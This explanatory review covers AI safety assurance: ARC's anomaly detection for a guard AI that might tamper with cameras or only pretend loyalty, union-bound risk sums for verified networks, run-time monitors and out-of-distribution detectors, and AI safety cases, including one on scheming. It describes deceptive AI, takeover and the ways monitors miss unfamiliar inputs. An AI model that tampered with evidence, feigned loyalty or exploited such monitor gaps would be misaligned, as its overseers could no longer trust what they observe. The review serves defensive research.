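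1. Collect many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and nobody has tampered with them.
2. Build a mechanistic explanation of why the cameras show the diamond in these cases. It should depend on the diamond actually being there.
3. In each new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for what the cameras show.
4. If it doesn't, raise an alarm.

If the AI stole the diamond and put a photograph in front of the cameras, the picture would look right for an unusual reason, which the anomaly detector could flag even if nobody had thought of this trick in advance. ARC would then train the model to avoid setting off both the anomaly detector and the catastrophe detector.

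It is hard to decide which reasons count as unusual. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots, which never appeared in the original cases, and the AI defeats them with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but for a new reason. Matolcsi expects false alarms even in much less exotic cases, such as when a robber uses a different type of drill. A looser definition would reduce these but could miss a model that is only pretending to be loyal. Such a model obeys during training and later betrays its owners for the same reason, to gain power, so in a sense it always acts for its usual reason.

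ARC has also considered looking for signs of tampering directly, by checking whether the cameras would still agree if the guard carried out only half of its actions. With an honest guard, the diamond might disappear, but every camera would show the same thing. With a dishonest guard that tampers with the cameras, one camera might show the diamond while another showed an empty vault. This test can also fail. If a robber is tampering with the cameras and an honest guard is protecting them, removing half of the guard's actions would produce the same inconsistency. According to Matolcsi, ARC had no solution to this problem.

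By 2026, work on anomaly detection was mostly on hold. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### Facts with no explanation inside the model

Matolcsi's central objection applies to all of these plans. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" for a reason that lies outside the network, in American history. An explanation of the network therefore has to accept that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" as a brute fact about the training data, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity. But if an explanation could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it would be useless for finding a model that behaves well only during tests. Matolcsi didn't see how to allow the first kind of fact and rule out the second.

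A search for explanations could also go too deep. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned any theory that connects them. Rediscovering gravity would improve the explanation, but it could use up the computation needed to find deception.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now had a clearer plan, which was to explain everything that follows from the computation and accept brute facts only about the data. For example, ARC had once considered treating the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact, but it now thinks an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning. ARC would also prefer the simplest facts about the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple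 facts shouldn't select it.

This reply gives a principled way to draw Matolcsi's line, but it also makes the plan more ambitious, as Christiano accepts. ARC can't test it without first explaining networks whose inputs are exactly defined, which it hasn't managed even for very small networks. Matolcsi, who no longer follows the work closely, didn't continue the argument, but had earlier put the chance of the full plan working at about zero. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%.

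### How much of the problem is in the detector

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* makes a more general criticism, that whether an AI does what people want depends on their intentions, the situation and the consequences, as well as on the model. Researchers often represent all of this with an abstraction such as a reward function or a catastrophe detector. Their formal work can then be rigorous, but most of the alignment problem still lies in defining the abstraction. The commenter compares judging an AI to judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted, which depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether new circumstances justified doing something else.

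In the same discussion, Christiano suggested that developers could avoid formally defining a takeover by asking the estimator how likely it is that something would look badly wrong if people investigated an incident. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over. But because the method relies on investigators' judgement, it would miss a takeover they wouldn't notice. Christiano acknowledges this gap. Closing it would require a way to refer to the real diamond and not just to what the cameras show, and he says that ARC's ideas for doing so are far from complete. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's research.

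The commenter accepts that mechanistic explanations could still give strong assurance that an agent follows a narrow rule, such as never taking an irreversible action without confirmation.

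## Combining a theorem with the assumptions it leaves unproved

A safety argument has to combine a theorem with premises that nobody has proved. If each premise can be given a failure rate, the sum of the rates is an upper bound on the risk, and the premise with the highest rate contributes most to that bound.

### Adding up what can go wrong

Take a worst-case theorem that property P holds of f(x) for every input x in the domain X, where f is the verified object. If a request leads to harm, at least one of the following has happened:

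- The input was outside X, so the theorem didn't apply to it.
- The running program departed from f, so the theorem was about a different output.
- The output had property P, and harm followed anyway.

There is no other possibility, because if the input is in X and the program agrees with f, the theorem guarantees that the output has property P. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, a rule known as the union bound. So

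P(harm) ≤ P(input outside X) + P(program departs from f) + P(output has P, but harm follows).

We can call these the domain, mismatch and residual terms. The residual term covers both a poorly chosen property and failures of the larger system, such as the collisions that Bak and Tran found. The union bound holds even if the events are dependent.

Suppose a service gets a million requests a day, with these rates:

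| Term | Rate | Cases per day, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mismatch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Residual | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Total | | 1,011 |

A stricter proof of the same theorem, such as one checked in Lean, would change none of these numbers, because the sum already treats the theorem as certain. A theorem that also covered 90% of the requests now outside the domain would reduce the total to 111. Developers could also study the requests outside the domain, all of which the sum counts as harmful. If they found that at most 1 in 100 leads to harm, the domain term would fall to 10 cases.

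An average-case guarantee adds its own term for the failures it allows. The cubic proof about the largest number in a list guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.9531. That accuracy would allow up to 46,900 failures per million requests, even if the requests followed the distribution the guarantee assumes.

Engineers already combine evidence in this way for cars and drones. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that accepts machine-checked proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions. If two parts of a system meet their requirements with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both do so with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, by the union bound on their failures.

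In one example, a car has to brake before it gets too close to the car in front. It estimates the distance by taking the median of readings from a radar, a laser and a camera. The makers of the radar and the laser guarantee that these sensors are accurate in certain conditions, and when two of the three readings are accurate, the median must be too. These conditions cover 35% of the simulated situations, so the tool can run all its tests on the other 65%. After eight hours of simulation, the tool guaranteed that the car keeps its distance with probability 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the makers' guarantees.

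The improvement depends on trusting the makers. The calculation also assumes that the brakes perform as required at least 99% of the time. That assumption accounts for one percentage point of the remaining 5.41%, and running the simulation longer would not remove it. The result applies only to the simulated world, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between the simulator and the road to future work.

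### How to measure each term

If failures occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p × n is about 3. So if n samples contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million samples without a failure. If one sample fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and showing the same thing takes about 4.7 million samples.

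The samples must also come from the conditions the claim is about. If developers update the model or move it to different hardware, earlier samples don't count towards the new system's limit. The rule also doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose inputs at random.

The domain term is the easiest to measure if a program can test whether an input is in X. The program can check every request, and nobody has to judge whether harm occurred. The count is exact for past traffic, but the mix of requests may change later.

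To estimate the mismatch term, developers can run the same requests through the deployed program and a slower, high-precision version of the verified network, then count the cases where only one output has the property. A computer can make three million such comparisons without human help. The high-precision version still rounds numbers, so it only approximates the exact network.

Estimating the residual term requires people to investigate what happened after the model responded. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need to investigate about 300,000 cases and find no harm in any of them. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of work for one person. They would also miss some harm, for instance if a patient followed bad advice and became ill months later.

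Uncertainty also adds up. If each of the three terms has its own 95% limit, the confidence that all three limits are correct is about 85%. Developers who want 95% confidence in the total need higher confidence in each limit, which increases the number of samples required by more than a third.

### Checking the domain while the system runs

A run-time monitor is a program that checks each input as it arrives. If the input lies in the proved domain, the network handles it. If not, the system uses a fallback, such as refusing the request or passing it to a person. The domain term then becomes

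P(outside X, and the monitor misses it) + P(outside X, the monitor catches it, and the fallback causes harm).

For some domains, a monitor can test exactly whether an input belongs. It can look up a prompt in a list like Somani's 1,280, or check that every number in an input lies within its proved range. Unless the monitor has a bug, this test catches every input outside the domain.

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* applies this idea to the aircraft networks. The researchers divided the possible encounters into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to find the boxes where a network always gives advice that the original table could give. In flight, a simple check finds the current box, and the system uses the network if the proof succeeded there. Otherwise, it looks up the advice in a saved part of the table. For the better networks, the list of failed boxes took up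 only about 4 kilobytes.

This fallback works because engineers already had a table they trusted. The boxes also assume fixed speeds for both aircraft. The researchers justify this by arguing that these speeds are usually the worst case, but an encounter at other speeds still lies outside the theorem, even if the check finds a box for it.

Some systems lack a safe fallback like a chatbot's option to refuse a request. An aircraft, for example, can't stop in mid-air. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler, trusted controller takes over when a monitored assumption fails. The monitor has to act early enough for that controller to recover the system.

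A monitor can also do some of the proving itself. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), the monitor calculates which states a system could reach over the next few steps and verifies the safety conditions in those states, without proving them in advance for every possible state. In a satellite rendezvous task, the extra computation was small.

### Detectors that learn what is unfamiliar

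When no exact test is available, developers can use a learned out-of-distribution detector, which scores how closely each input resembles familiar data. Researchers often set the score threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure how many unfamiliar inputs it also accepts.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested many detectors on 655 difficult images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes of object. The images show objects that belong to none of those classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb but had been labelled as an electric ray. Every detector accepted more than half of the 655 images. On 11 older test sets, with one strong classifier, the best detector for each set accepted between 1.2% and 48.2%. Some of those sets contain images that do belong to an ImageNet class, which makes the detectors look worse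 than they are. On NINCO, whose makers removed such images, the best detector accepted 16.9%.

Detectors can do even worse on particular look-alikes. *ICONIC-444* (2026) reports that the best detector on its almond task accepted 93.4% of images of rye flakes and 79.4% of images of blanched peanuts.

The table applies the ImageNet error rates to the service with a million requests a day, assuming that the fallback is always safe.

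| Monitor | Outside requests accepted | Harmful cases, at most | Ordinary requests sent to the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,011 | 0 |
| Exact test | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Detector with NINCO's error rate | 169 | 180 | about 50,000 |
| Detector with the lowest rate on the difficult images | 512 | 523 | about 50,000 |

Detectors improve greatly when they are given information about what to detect. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave one model the correct names of the outside objects, it accepted only 6% of the images. Operators of a deployed system rarely have those names.

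Even a perfect detector of this kind wouldn't test membership in X. A new photograph of a dog resembles the training data of a classifier trained on dogs, but it probably lies outside every small region that a verifier has covered. The detector would accept the photograph even though the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

### Two views of what a proof is worth

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that there are substantial gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Model weights are far too large for current verifiers, and proofs that treat floating-point numbers as real numbers reach irrelevant conclusions. Adding a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, still leaves a gap, because somebody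 has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to work directly on what could go wrong and why, but still wants formal verification as one method among several.

Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, is more optimistic about proofs. Dougherty thinks a proof rules out failures to meet the specification, so people can concentrate on how the specification differs from the world. Dougherty makes an exception for side channels, which are routes such as timing that the formal model leaves out.

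Dougherty's position amounts to saying that the domain and mismatch terms in the sum are close to zero, which would leave 10 of the 1,011 cases. That is plausible for a small program proved correct for every input, although the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in connecting code show that the mismatch term needs checking even there. The position is wrong for a network with a narrow proved domain, where the domain term makes up 99% of the total. Dougherty doesn't claim otherwise, and considers proofs about the weights of large models a dead end because they would take too many resources. Dougherty instead proposes using proofs to secure infrastructure and to let an AI run code only if it can prove that the code meets a specification written by people.

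Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof leaves several gaps, but the sum shows that their sizes can differ greatly. Rounding belongs to the mismatch term, which contributes one case in the example, and Murray found that rounding had only tiny effects in small image classifiers. The objection about world models is more serious because it concerns the residual term, which is the hardest to measure. In this example, though, an exact check on the domain would be the most useful step.

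The value of the proof also depends on what developers would know without it. If the network would otherwise violate the property on 1 request in 100, proving a corrected version would prevent about 10,000 violations a day. But if the running program had already handled three million random requests within the domain without a violation, that test would support the same limit of 1,011 with 95% confidence, because it also covers cases where the program departs from the verified network. The proof would still help against attackers, because the test covers only random requests.

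### Recording the assumptions in a safety case

A safety case is a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. People writing a safety case divide its main claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, which may include a proof. An unproved assumption then appears as a claim that somebody has to defend.

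Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold. The evidence comes from a red team, people paid to get round the safeguards, and the developer uses the time they need to estimate the risk. There is no theorem in this case, but a theorem would need similar claims to connect it to deployment:

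| Claim | What it assumes | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| C2.2.1.2 | The test requests represent what users will ask for. | Domain |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the deployed ones. | Mismatch |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in the evaluation as it does in deployment. | Mismatch |
| C1 | The assistant can't cause this class of harm except by helping novices in the way studied. | Residual |

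The case also deals with changing conditions. The developer keeps testing after release, forecasts the risk a month ahead, and commits to correcting any problem within that month.

Published arguments about real models can leave out even basic assumptions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers called the argument unusually explicit, but it didn't define severe harm or say whether the system included tools and long-term memory, or how long the conclusion would hold. Without a definition of severe harm, nobody can estimate the residual term. The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires skilled concealment. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

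Safety engineers call a doubt that could undermine a claim a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each one, including the reason for the doubt, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. If the writers dismiss a doubt, they record why, so that reviewers can check their reasoning.

Some assumptions are simplifications known to be false. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend listing these and showing that each is "true enough" for the decision. An example would be the assumption that the network computes with exact numbers. Murray's results support treating this as true enough for some small classifiers that use 32-bit numbers, but not for a language model running in a 16-bit format.

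Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from design until the system is retired. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose linking the written assumptions to run-time monitors. In their example, a robot inspects a nuclear store and slows down or stops when radiation is high. If a monitor detected that an assumption about the robot's sensors no longer held, it would reopen the claim that depends on that assumption, and engineers would have to provide new evidence. They have so far built only the design stage, which includes a tool that updates the written argument when some of the verification results change.
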